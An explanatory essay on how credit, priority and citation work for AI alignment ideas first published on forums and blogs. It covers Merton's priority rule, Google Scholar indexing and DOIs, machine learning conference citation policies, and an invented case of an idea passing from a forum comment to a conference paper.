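# Credit, Priority and Citation for Alignment Ideas Published Informally

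## Where alignment ideas appear and how scientists get credit

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Much of it grew up outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as fringe, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article from a news outlet that covers AI. Alignment researchers built their own places to publish. Many of their best-known ideas began as *informal publication*, meaning research that someone makes public without peer review or a scholarly archive, for example in a forum post, blog or shared document. (Peer review is the practice of having other specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.)

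One such idea is "prosaic AI alignment", the proposal that researchers should prepare for very capable AI built from techniques they already know. Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, published it on a personal blog in November 2016. *Prosaic AI alignment*, a retrospective by Morgan S (2026), called the post a foundational text whose way of thinking became standard "even if people forgot the original arguments". An idea can spread widely while its source is forgotten, and in a field that publishes informally, it is often unclear whom later authors should credit.

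### The venues

LessWrong is a public discussion site that began as a forum about human reasoning. Anyone can open an account, but moderators read every newcomer's first comment. In a draft guide for new users, the site's team warned that they might reject a weak first submission and that understanding the site's "rationality fundamentals" would improve its chances. The moderators keep rejected content in a public section, which they announced in LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*. In 2026 the team extended its automatic filter for AI-written posts to established users, so their posts are also rejected if they score too high as AI output. Any further checking is left to readers, who can vote and comment. Nobody has to certify that a post is correct or search for earlier versions of the idea.

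A post stays on the site as a dated page under whatever name the author chose, with its score and discussion attached. The author can still edit it. The site also hosts "quick takes", which are comment-length notes gathered on one page per user. *Q Home's Shortform* (Q Home, 2022) is one such page and now has 81 comments, each with its own link. Even a two-line remark therefore has a link and a date, but it has no title to help a stranger find it.

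The Alignment Forum, launched in 2018, is a narrower site that the LessWrong team runs on the same database. Only members can post there directly. In the Forum's 2021 Q&A page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team put the membership at about 50 to 100 and said that working on alignment professionally, even doing really great work, was not enough to join. Members can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. When a non-member submits something to the Forum, it appears on LessWrong immediately. Forum staff promise to decide within three days whether to accept it to the Forum, and to give at least a one-sentence explanation if they decline.

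The AI Alignment Forum team described the site's "distributed rating of quality" as "peer review", and put that phrase in quotation marks themselves. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue described below, think a few posts attract deep scrutiny but anything short of the most popular work often gets no expert review. Both accounts can be true. Promotion to the Forum means that an established researcher or an administrator thought a post worth colleagues' time, which is useful to know but much less than a referee's report. The Forum also welcomes any thought a researcher would mention to a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. In most fields such remarks go unpublished, but on the Forum they get a public date, which could support a claim to have come first.

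Personal blogs have the fewest rules. The owner decides what to post, nobody else has to check it, and the record lasts as long as the owner keeps the site up. Staff at a *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, usually need clearance to publish on the company's blog. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly to judge how they would look. This is one anonymous account of one company. But wherever posts need clearance, the date on a post shows when the company released the work, which may be well after its researchers had the idea.

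A *preprint* is a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. New authors generally need an endorsement from an established author to post there. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they do not peer-review it. arXiv's record is much firmer than a forum's because it keeps every version with its date and gives the paper a *persistent identifier*, a permanent reference code meant to keep working if the document moves. Forum posts usually have only a web address, which matters a great deal when databases are involved. Machine learning researchers took to preprints partly for speed and partly, as Transformer reports, to lower the odds of getting "scooped", or beaten to publication.

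In machine learning the prestigious formal venues are conferences, mainly NeurIPS and ICML, which publish accepted papers in permanent proceedings. Anyone may submit, and reviewers, many of whom have competing submissions, judge the papers in one large annual batch without being told who wrote them. The organisers of one smaller conference have replaced the annual batch with year-round submissions. The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) explained that assigning every reviewer at once had meant choosing them by availability and not necessarily by expertise. A reviewer who does not know the relevant subfield is less likely to notice that an idea has already appeared on a forum. Another complaint is that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, and that three months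 at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings with lighter review, and workshop papers usually do not count as formal publications.

Journals matter less in machine learning than in most sciences, and until 2026 alignment had no journal of its own. The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions that October (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). Its founders have tried to borrow from the forums. The journal pays reviewers and lists manuscripts under review on its website so that any researcher can volunteer to referee one. A reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper, which is supposed to cover, among other things, how the paper relates to earlier work. But the journal is for finished papers. Its editors require a preprint under the authors' real names, treat the published article as the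 permanent version of record, and decline position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. That last rule would exclude much of what made the Alignment Forum influential.

### Priority, citation and the Matthew effect

*Priority* is the standing of having been first to make a finding or idea public. The sociologist Robert Merton made it a subject of study in his 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery". He wanted to explain why scientists fight so bitterly over who came first, as Newton did with Leibniz over the calculus. Vanity seemed a poor explanation, because modest people fought too, and so did bystanders with nothing to gain. Merton argued that science as an institution values originality above almost everything else and rewards it with recognition, so a scientist who loses priority loses that reward. Philosophers of science now speak of the *priority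 rule*, the convention that most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever published it first and little goes to the runner-up, who may have worked just as hard.

The rule is useful because it pushes people to share results quickly, but it also rewards *flag-planting*, which means posting an early or thin result mainly to claim priority. In an early example from 1676, Robert Hooke published the law of the spring as a scrambled string of letters, which fixed a date without revealing the law. He published the solution two years later.

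The rule is hard to apply because different people often make the same discovery. *Merton's sociology of science* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Merton observed that this has happened independently thousands of times in the history of science, sometimes almost at once and sometimes years apart. Merton thought such repeats were almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge has accumulated and enough investigators are looking at the same problem. Many people have pointed out this pattern of repeated discovery, and Merton (1963) counted lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among them.

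Researchers call earlier public work *prior work* when it is close enough to a new paper that the paper is expected to cite it. *Concurrent work* is similar work that appeared so close in time that neither side is expected to have built on the other. *Rediscovery* is publishing an idea as new without knowing that it was already public. Merton's explanation suggests that all three should be common in alignment, because many alignment researchers study the same few models and problems. Resemblance between a post and a later paper is therefore weak evidence of copying.

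Scientists usually get credit through citation. Citing an earlier work sends readers to it and acknowledges its influence, and since references are easy to count, hiring committees and funders count them. This credit is unevenly distributed. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton called this the *Matthew effect*, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving to those who already have. He found it in joint papers by authors of unequal fame and in cases where scientists of unequal rank independently made the same discovery. His evidence was testimony, but it came from people whom the effect had helped, which makes it harder to dismiss as grievance. Attempts to measure the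 effect came later, and the term now covers institutions as well as people.

Merton also saw a benefit in a famous name, since it helps a good paper get noticed when scientists read very little of what their colleagues publish. One study from the period found that a given chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. One laureate said a student would get too little credit for a paper that carried the laureate's name, but that perhaps nobody would read it otherwise.

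### First, cited, author, thanked

People who complain that they "got no credit" for an idea may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

A timestamp can prove who published an idea first, but that brings no credit until somebody checks it. Citation depends on later authors, who have to know of the work and judge it closely related enough to mention. The team that writes a paper decides who counts as an author. Many medical journals follow a code from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final text and accepted responsibility for it. Someone who only supplied the idea does not qualify, although the committee also tells teams to give anyone who meets the first condition a chance to meet the rest. Machine learning has no comparably influential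 code, and teams mostly decide authorship among themselves.

A line of thanks at the end of the paper is the easiest of the four to give, and it adds nothing to a citation count. It can even draw attention away from the people who wrote the paper. One of the laureates Merton quotes admitted to skipping over a list of unfamiliar authors and noticing only the senior person thanked for "advice and encouragement".

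Another laureate told of a scientist who had an idea for an experiment and asked around for somebody to run it, but nobody would. Others eventually ran it and won the Nobel Prize. The laureate said of the first scientist, "As it is, he's a footnote." Whether that is unjust depends on how much of a discovery one thinks lies in the idea and how much in showing that it works. Forum authors and experimentalists tend to have different instincts about this, and no rule of priority settles it.

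### An invented case

Suppose that in March a software engineer named Ines comments on somebody else's LessWrong post. She suggests testing whether an AI model believes its own answers by showing it those answers as though a rival model had written them, then seeing whether it still defends them. The date on the comment proves that she had the idea first. But the comment has no title, and anyone who searches for the topic will land on the post above it, which is about something else. Readers who like the suggestion remember it but forget where they saw it.

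In June, an independent researcher named Tomasz tries the method on one small model and writes a full post about it, calling it the rival test. He half remembers reading something similar, which was Ines's comment, but he doesn't know her name and thanks "a commenter here" without a link. An Alignment Forum member promotes the post, and people begin to speak of Tomasz's rival test.

A university group of four runs the test on six large models and publishes a preprint in September. One of the students has found Tomasz's June post, and Tomasz comments on a draft. The group could make him a co-author or put his post in the reference list, but they thank him in the acknowledgements and link to the post in a footnote, where a program that counts references may well miss it. They do not look for work from before June, so Ines gets no credit. If Tomasz had written a preprint himself, he would have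 been *dual publishing*, which means releasing the same work both as an informal post and as a formal paper. Later authors would then have had his work in a form they were used to citing.

The group then submits the paper to a conference and removes the acknowledgements because review is anonymous. Referees ask for two more comparisons, which push the paper over the page limit, so the group cuts the footnote too. After acceptance, the group restores the acknowledgements but forgets the footnote. The proceedings version appears the following spring, and most later papers cite it. The last of its four authors is a well-known professor, and people soon call the rival test the professor's idea. If a frontier lab had blogged about the same test in the October after the preprint, the lab and the university group could fairly have called each other's work concurrent, and neither would have had much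 reason to look for a comment from March.

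## How forum posts get into scholarly databases and stay there

In the invented case, the university group cut a footnote that linked to Tomasz's post. The footnote might not have helped Tomasz anyway. Many researchers look up citation counts in Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, which collects citations from the reference list at the end of a paper. It also needs a record of the cited work to attach them to, and a forum post may not have one.

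### How Google Scholar reads a page

A crawler is a program that finds articles by following links from a website's homepage. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* ask site owners to keep every article within ten simple links of the homepage and to show visitors at least the full abstract without making them log in, dismiss a pop-up or scroll. Google also wants the site to consist mainly of scholarly articles. Technical reports and drafts count, but news, editorials and book reviews do not. LessWrong has many book reviews and much other material that no journal would publish, so on a strict reading it fails this test, regardless of the quality of its best research posts.

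The software then has to work out the title, the author and the date. The reliable way is for the site to supply them in "meta tags", which are lines of a page's code that readers don't see. For Paul Christiano's 2016 post on prosaic alignment, they would look like this:

```
<meta name="citation_title" content="Prosaic AI alignment">
<meta name="citation_author" content="Christiano, Paul">
<meta name="citation_publication_date" content="2016">
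```

A page needs all three tags. If one is missing, Google ignores the others and guesses from the layout, taking the largest text near the top as the title and the slightly smaller text beside it as the authors. Google says that these guesses sometimes fail and that a failure can keep a page out of the index. Sometimes the software mistakes the site's name for the article's title. When that happens across a whole site, all the articles appear to have the same title, and Google may discard many of them as duplicates.

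The software links citations last. It searches each paper for a heading such as "References" or "Bibliography", splits the list below it into entries, and tries to match each entry to a record it already holds. It is built to read formal citations in a common format, without commentary, so an entry like "See Christiano's blog for a related idea" would probably match nothing.

Google Scholar also treats files with very similar content as one work, even when they sit on different websites under different names, as *Accurate bibliographic metadata and google scholar* explains. If an author pastes a post almost unchanged into a preprint, the two may end up sharing a record, but they probably won't if the author completely rewrites the post.

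New papers usually enter the index within weeks, but correcting an existing record takes six to nine months and can take several years on very large sites. Google also says that it cannot effectively index several papers in one file or several abstracts on one page. That rules out Ines's comment, which shares a page with somebody else's post. Cam complained in *Cam's Shortform* that ordinary search engines index LessWrong's quick takes poorly too.

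### Citation tags and citation buttons

Gwern Branwen publishes long essays on the personal site gwern.net and got them into Google Scholar by copying tags from the science writer Michael Nielsen's websites, which Branwen knew were already indexed. Branwen's list has the three tags above, two more that give the address of the full text and mark it as free to read, and several that social networks use for link previews. Branwen wasn't sure which tags got the essays indexed, though Google requires only the title, author and date.

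With the tags in place, Branwen still merges records when Google Scholar splits one work into two, and checks the search results for "gwern" by hand to find papers that have used the site's datasets. Few forum authors are likely to do this for a single post.

People who ask for citation support often want a button that produces an entry in BibTeX, a text format for references. Authors paste the entry into the file that generates their bibliography. In *Add the ability to cite questions and answers*, ahsteele described how this works on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites for mathematics and theoretical computer science. A reader clicks "share", then "cite", and copies the result. Distill, an online machine learning journal, printed a ready-made entry at the foot of every article. In *Academic citations* (2026), Red Blob Games looked to Distill as a model because the academic papers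 that cited the Red Blob Games site had all cited it differently.

A button like this saves the citing author a few minutes and makes references more uniform, which should help Google's software match them. But it doesn't create a record in Google Scholar. A perfect BibTeX entry for a post that isn't indexed there gives readers a clear reference but may add nothing to the citation count of the post's author. The tags help with indexing but don't help someone typing up a bibliography.

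### What LessWrong and the Alignment Forum offer

Users asked for a citation button on both sites some years ago, and Yalvacer later asked again in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*. Someone who could approve changes to the site's code replied that a BibTeX option in the post menu seemed reasonable, and offered to review and accept the code if anyone wrote it. It is unclear whether anyone did. Yalvacer thought the missing button partly explained why policy reports largely ignore research on these sites. That is a guess, and doubts about citing unreviewed work seem a stronger explanation than a small inconvenience. Authors can cite a post without a button. When a student asked *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, one answer was to enter the post as a blog in Zotero, a free reference manager.

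The position on tags is less clear. The best evidence comes from the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site that until recently shared its code with LessWrong. In 2022, the post *Google Scholar is now listing (some) EA Forum posts* reported that the listings had the wrong titles. Another user searched for the site's address and got about 48 results, although Google warns that such counts are unreliable. One academic suggested that Google had found the posts by following citations in scholarly articles.

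An EA Forum developer had already written code for the tags but hesitated to switch it on, because most posts on the site were not academic and Google might treat the tags as spam. A commenter who worked in search engine optimisation was more than 90% confident that Google would ignore anything it didn't want, but could cite only experience. It is unclear whether the tags went live there or on LessWrong. Any author can check by searching a post's source code for `citation_title`, then searching Google Scholar for the post's title.

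Gwern.net and the EA Forum both got pages into the index, so Google evidently does not require a site to look like a journal. The wrong titles on the EA Forum's entries are also what one would expect if software had to infer them.

Tools built from citation data also tend to miss posts that have no database record. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post from 2026, describes one such tool. Its compiler started from about 350 papers, collected about 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude read the roughly 3,000 that were clearly about AI safety. The compiler warned that this method underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv record. Forums were far better represented in an older bibliography of the field, from around 2020. Of its 358 web items, 161 were posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong or the EA Forum.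 Its makers said that a machine-readable citation system would be extremely helpful if they ever tried to cover blogs completely.

### Getting a persistent identifier

Google Scholar helps readers find a post but doesn't keep links to it working if it moves. An author needs a persistent identifier for that, and the best-known kind is the DOI (digital object identifier). A publisher registers the DOI with an agency such as Crossref, along with the authors, title and current web address, and the DOI link forwards readers to that address. If the document moves, old references that use the DOI still work as long as the publisher updates the registered address.

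arXiv charges nothing and lists every author. The cost is the labour of turning a post into something that arXiv's moderators will accept.

Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, has much looser requirements. It accepts most kinds of research file and gives each upload a DOI. Swamidass (2018) announced that Peaceful Science, a forum about science and religion, would use Zenodo to give key posts DOIs, and invited members to request them. Somebody has to upload each item and enter the authors' names, which is easy for an essay but awkward for a long thread where the good idea appears in a late comment. Later edits to the live post do not change the deposited copy.

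Rogue Scholar, an archive for scholarly blogs that Martin Fenner launched in 2023, automates most of this. According to Crossref's *Scholarly blogs and their place in the research nexus*, it collects posts through a blog's feed, a machine-readable list of entries, then archives them and gives them DOIs. Crossref uses the service for its own blog, and built a new feed that lists each post's authors with their ORCID iDs, which distinguish researchers who share a name. Staff who write on an organisation's blog can therefore keep individual credit.

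Rogue Scholar (2025) is free for authors and readers, but authors give up some control over their text. The SIGCSE journal club, a reading group on computing education whose posts now have DOIs, explained that the full text of every post is published under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution. A single blogger can easily agree to that, but a forum would have to settle the licence for thousands of authors, some of whom left years ago.

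Registration can also bring in citations made before a blog joined Rogue Scholar. Crossref's software can recognise an ordinary link to a blog post in a reference list and count it as a citation of the post's DOI. The blog Open Access News ran from 2003 to 2010 and joined only in 2025, yet Crossref had found 22 scholarly citations to its posts, according to *Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production* by Front Matter, which hosts Rogue Scholar. That is not many for seven years of posts, and Front Matter concedes that scholars rarely cite blog posts. Still, an alignment blog from 2016 could in principle recover old citations this way if the citing papers included links to its posts in their reference lists.

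Mathematical logicians had a simpler method long before Rogue Scholar existed. Since 2010, André Nies has edited the Logic Blog, a shared document where logicians announce results, "park" them for later use or seek comments before submitting to a journal. Contributors write in a shared Dropbox folder. Two or three months after the end of each year, one editor submits the whole volume to arXiv as a single document, and contributors don't have to turn two-page notes into papers.

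Contributors keep their names in the volume. The contents list in Nies (2022), *Logic Blog 2021*, credits each piece to its authors, and Nies (2020), *Logic Blog 2019*, gives a model citation with Henry Towsner as the author of a section and Nies as the editor of the volume. Nies adds that the blog produces citations on Google Scholar once it is on arXiv. But Google says it cannot effectively index several papers in one file, so those citations probably go to the volume as a whole and may do little for a contributor who needs a citation count for a job application. A result from January also gets its arXiv date more than a year later, and the 2011 volume did not reach arXiv until March 2014. In a field as quick as alignment, that date would come too late to settle most questions of priority.

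### When posts change and sites move

Forum posts stay editable, so a reader who follows a reference years later may see text that the citing author never saw. This is a serious problem when two people disagree about who had an idea first. An author who cites a post can save a dated snapshot of it with the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of web pages, and link to the snapshot as well. Fenner (2023) announced in *Starting November, all Rogue Scholar blog posts will be archived* that posts from participating blogs would be saved this way automatically.

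Rogue Scholar runs on about €4,000 a year and a great deal of unpaid work. If it closed, Crossref would still hold the bibliographic details and the Internet Archive would still hold copies of the posts, but someone would have to redirect the DOIs to those copies.

Moving a site can break all its old links. Google Scholar tells site owners to redirect each old address to the matching new one and warns them not to redirect every address to the homepage. Articles can drop out of the index if the crawler gets errors when it returns.

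Informal writing on alignment has already moved between websites several times. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was set up around 2015 for mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning agent should behave. The Alignment Forum later replaced it, partly because the old site had become hard to maintain. Arbital, an explanatory website where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many early accounts of alignment concepts, is still readable through GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong and related sites. But if a paper cites an original Arbital address, the link works only as long as someone maintains a redirect.

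The EA Forum began its own move in June 2026. In *EA Forum Update*, Etherington (2026) explained that the old code was slow to fix and expensive to host, and that the site had less than one full-time engineer. The move broke at least one connection with LessWrong. A user who tried to cross-post an article there got an error message, and according to an AI model the user asked to investigate, the new code lacked the cross-posting function. Citation tags could disappear in the same way, and fewer people would notice.

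Links to frontier labs' papers stop working as well. In 2019 OpenAI published *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Ray, Josh Achiam and Dario Amodei, as a file on its own servers. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found that Semantic Scholar, another large database of papers, listed it with an expired link and omitted Ray, the first author. The paper had also picked up a wrong arXiv number, which hundreds of later citations repeat. OpenAI still hosts the paper at a different address, where anyone could have checked the authors' names.

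Sakai and colleagues found this case while looking for references to works that do not exist. They extracted about 740,000 references from 17,842 papers published at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They used software to check the references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences against databases of real papers, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found 295 papers with at least one fictitious reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025, and they regard this as a minimum. AI writing tools are the obvious possible cause, but Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming that they are always the source. Google Scholar itself had an entry for a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based" attacks on language models, which published papers have cited.

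The study gives no error rate for references to forum posts because it focused on works that should appear in arXiv or the conference archive. Forum posts have no comparable archive to check references against. Sakai and colleagues advise authors to copy references from the primary source. For a forum post, that source is a page its author may have edited since posting it.

### What AI search cites

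More and more people now skip the databases and ask AI systems that search the web and cite what they find. Google Scholar's rules don't apply to these systems. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten such services in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Wenxin, a Chinese service, drew 70.8% of its citations from just 20 sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Reddit was the most-cited site on both Google's AI search and Grok, Wikipedia on ChatGPT, and YouTube on Perplexity. Of the ten sites that each service cited most, between six and ten let ordinary users publish, so informal publication clearly doesn't prevent a source from being cited by these services.

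Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models*, studied about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries. YouTube again led the independent sites, but the top ten together supplied under 20% of such citations. The site a page belonged to predicted citation far better than most features of the page itself. Structured data, a machine-readable label that marketers recommend, appeared to help, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same site. Citation tags are a different kind of label, but this result is a reason to doubt that they would help in AI search as they do in Google Scholar.

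Neither study measured how often AI search leads people to alignment posts, so that remains unknown. Liu and colleagues asked about products, technical documentation, news and personal experience. Moore and Dunne asked about business software, and they work for a company that measures how often AI systems cite its clients.

Two of Moore and Dunne's findings would be bad for the originators of ideas if they also hold for research questions. The services favoured recent pages, with a median age of about five months for the pages Claude cited and eight for ChatGPT's. The page feature that best predicted citation was how closely the page's words matched the question's. Somebody who asks where the rival test came from will use the name Tomasz gave it, which doesn't appear in Ines's comment from March.

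## When machine learning papers cite forum posts

Researchers choose their own references, so they can cite a forum post that no database lists. But machine learning conferences publish rules about which earlier work a submission has to mention, and reviewers can mark a paper down for leaving out something important.

### What the conferences require

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has had a citation policy since 2018. The other rules that matter most to alignment researchers come from NeurIPS (2026), ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All four treat work as concurrent if it came out shortly before the submission deadline, but their cutoffs differ.

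| Venue | What counts as concurrent | How authors should treat unreviewed work |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | Papers that appeared less than three months before the deadline | Cite it if it is relevant, though not knowing about it can be an excuse |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Treat arXiv papers like published ones |
| ICML 2026 | Work made public less than two months before the deadline of 28 January 2026 | Use judgement and follow the practice of the subfield |
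| ICLR 2026 | Papers published on or after 24 July 2025, two months before the deadline | Cite it if they know of it, with no duty to compare results |

The NeurIPS window was also about two months, since NeurIPS set its deadline for abstracts at 4 May.

These windows mostly excuse authors from extra experiments, not from giving credit. If a rival team publishes a similar method ten weeks before an ACL deadline, authors submitting there don't have to run a detailed comparison, but ACL still expects them to cite and discuss the rival's paper as far as they can. NeurIPS expects the same, and promises not to reject a submission because of how it compares with concurrent work. ICML does not require authors to discuss concurrent work.

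A window also doesn't show whether anybody copied. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, however recently it appeared, and requires authors to cite it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* likewise requires authors to cite publications that significantly influenced them. ACL tells reviewers to disregard concurrent papers when judging a submission's novelty, unless there is evidence of influence. The length of the window is an administrative choice, and it changes. For its 2025 conference, ICLR announced a four-month window but illustrated it with a date only three months before the deadline. A year later the window was two months.

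None of these rules mentions forum posts, so authors have to work out whether the wording covers them. ACL's clearly does, because authors should cite relevant prior work "regardless of when and how that work was presented to the community". ACL's guidelines for authors add only that the work should appear sound. ICML's window applies to any work "made public", which would include a post, but for unreviewed papers ICML advises authors to follow the best practices of their subfield. That advice is a fair argument for citing forum posts in alignment, where researchers routinely discuss them, though it would be a weak one in computer vision.

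The NeurIPS rules are harder to interpret. The rule on concurrent work covers "papers", and the area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a submission, decides difficult cases, including what counts as the date of publication. The same handbook also recognises preprints on personal websites and social media. A full research write-up on LessWrong could probably count as a preprint, but a two-line comment could not. ICLR's 2026 rules are the least helpful to forum authors. They excuse researchers for not knowing about papers that exist only on arXiv, and a forum post can hardly have a stronger claim than an arXiv paper. ICLR's 2027 guidelines tell authors to cite all related work, but this appears in an answer to a question about citing their own preprints.

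Knowingly taking an idea from a post without credit is more serious than overlooking the post. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) defines plagiarism to include using someone else's ideas without acknowledgement, even if the work was never formally published. It lists online essays among the things an author can plagiarise, and most Alignment Forum posts are online essays. Under the policy, authors who develop an idea that came from an AI model should also search the literature for earlier versions and cite them. This is sensible, because a model trained on forum text may repeat somebody's suggestion without attribution.

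Reviewers have little power to enforce any of this when the missing work is a post. ACL asks them to point out relevant unreviewed work but generally not to penalise authors for missing it. Under the guidelines of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences, a missing reference is a fault only if the work was highly relevant and "published" at least three months before the deadline. Putting a paper on arXiv doesn't count as publishing it. Reviewers are to list any other missing reference under "suggestions". ICML tells reviewers to consider whether the missing work would change the paper's conclusions, which a post that merely contained the idea first seldom would.

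ICLR does give outsiders a way to complain. It posts submissions publicly, and for the 2027 conference it scheduled a discussion period from 29 October to 11 November 2026 in which anyone with an account could comment under their own name. Authors could revise their papers during that period. A forum author who recognised an idea in a submission could link to the original post before the conference made its decision.

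In the invented case of the rival test, whether the university group must cite Tomasz's June post depends on the venue. The group read the post and built its whole project on it. If the group submitted to ICLR in September under the 2026 rules, the post would be too old to count as concurrent, but ICLR would only encourage a citation because the post was unreviewed. ACL would require one because the post influenced the work. NeurIPS would too, if the area chair accepted a forum post as a paper. The group never saw Ines's March comment, so even ACL would probably excuse the group for not citing it.

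### What authors actually do

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often research papers cite LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research up to November 2023, left out both forums and arXiv, and suggested that later studies include them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much larger collection, narrowing 102,329 papers from twelve conferences to 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. They studied co-authorship rather than citations, partly because they consider citations a noisy measure of influence.

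The reference lists of two papers from 2025 give some idea of the practice. The first paper is Roytburg and Miller's own academic study, written at two American universities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, was written mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one relies on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a human judges who is right.

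| Paper | References | Forum posts | Blog posts | Forum and blog posts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | 53 | 4 (7.5%) | 2 (3.8%) | 6 (11.3%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 58 | 1 (1.7%) | 2 (3.4%) | 3 (5.2%) |

Two papers illustrate the practice but are too few to estimate a rate for the field. The counts also depend slightly on how sources are classified. Buhl and colleagues cite a page about safety cases on the Institute's own website, and counting it as a blog post would raise their total to seven, or 13.2%.

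Buhl and colleagues rely on informal work more than the percentages suggest. Their safety case holds only in a "low-stakes" setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They take that concept from a 2021 post on Paul Christiano's blog, which they cite at least three times. Christiano defines a setting as low-stakes when the most damage any single decision can do, multiplied by the delay before the developers retrain the system, is small compared with everything at stake.

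They also need a form of debate that avoids the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a debater wins with a false argument because neither side can find the flaw in any practical amount of time. They cite a 2020 Alignment Forum post by Beth Barnes for this problem. Their use of forum posts goes beyond background and opinion, since they also cite one by Barnes and Christiano, alongside a paper, for a theoretical result. If the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems far too hard to solve in practice.

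It is less clear that strangers get cited in the same way. Geoffrey Irving is an author of both the safety case and one of the four forum posts in its reference list. Barnes, who wrote or co-wrote two more, commented on the draft, as did Jacob Hilton, who wrote one of the two blog posts. So four of the six informal references are to work by people who wrote the safety case or commented on it. This could simply be because few people work on debate and the experts are likely to know one another. But if authors mostly learn of posts through colleagues, posts by outsiders like Tomasz will tend to go uncited.

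### References with the wrong author

A forum post can appear in a reference list without its author getting any credit. Roytburg and Miller cite only one forum post, "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings" (2022), which the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote, but their reference list gives the author as "Alignment Forum".

The web address in the entry is correct, so a reader who follows it will see Ngo's name. But anyone who searches the reference list for Ngo will find nothing, and a program that matches citations by author has no author name with which to link this one to Ngo. By contrast, the safety case by Buhl and colleagues cites an arXiv preprint by Ngo and two co-authors and names all three. arXiv provides a ready-made reference that includes the authors' names, and the forums may still not provide one.

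The rest of the reference list suggests that this is ordinary carelessness rather than academic disdain for forums. Roytburg and Miller name a journal, *Frontiers in Human Dynamics*, as the author of one of its own articles. Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety is listed under its website's name. An article about arXiv's records has no author, while a Medium post has its author's name. Such errors affect forum posts differently because a database can often match a faulty reference to a journal article by its title, whereas a forum post may have no record to match.

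Even a correct entry would have credited Ngo for something slightly different from what his post does. Roytburg and Miller cite the post when they introduce the distinction between outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) and inner alignment (making sure that the system adopts it). As its title suggests, the post compares ways of framing that distinction, which Evan Hubinger and four co-authors had already set out in a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Buhl and colleagues cite that paper when they divide the alignment problem in much the same way. Writers can easily end up citing a clear later explanation instead of the original, whether each is a post or a paper.

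Careless references have also become riskier for authors. ICLR (2026) checked the references in its submissions for works that do not exist, using software that searched bibliographic databases and the web. The software raised many false alarms, some of them because authors had translated the non-English titles of papers they cited. At least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission before the conference could reject it, and authors could appeal. Bibliographic databases often lack forum posts, so the software has to find them through its web search. A reference with the wrong author and a slightly altered title might well trigger a false alarm, though a person who followed a working link would clear it quickly.

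### Whether papers should cite posts

A citation lets readers trace an idea to its source. Someone who doubts that obfuscated arguments are a real obstacle can follow the safety case's reference to Barnes's post and judge the evidence there. If the safety case had cited nothing, or only a later paper that repeats the problem, the reader would have had to search for the post. Sometimes the originator has published no formal version, as with the logit lens, a method for inspecting a language model's intermediate steps that first appeared in a LessWrong post.

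Fairness is the other main reason. Merton argued that science rewards originality with recognition, and a person whose method others use has earned some even if it wasn't published in a journal. The same principle would oblige forum authors to cite academic work, which became an issue in the dispute over steering vectors in 2023 and 2024. A citation also takes up very little space, because the reference list doesn't count towards the page limit at NeurIPS or ICLR. The university group that cut its footnote to save space could have moved Tomasz's post to the references instead.

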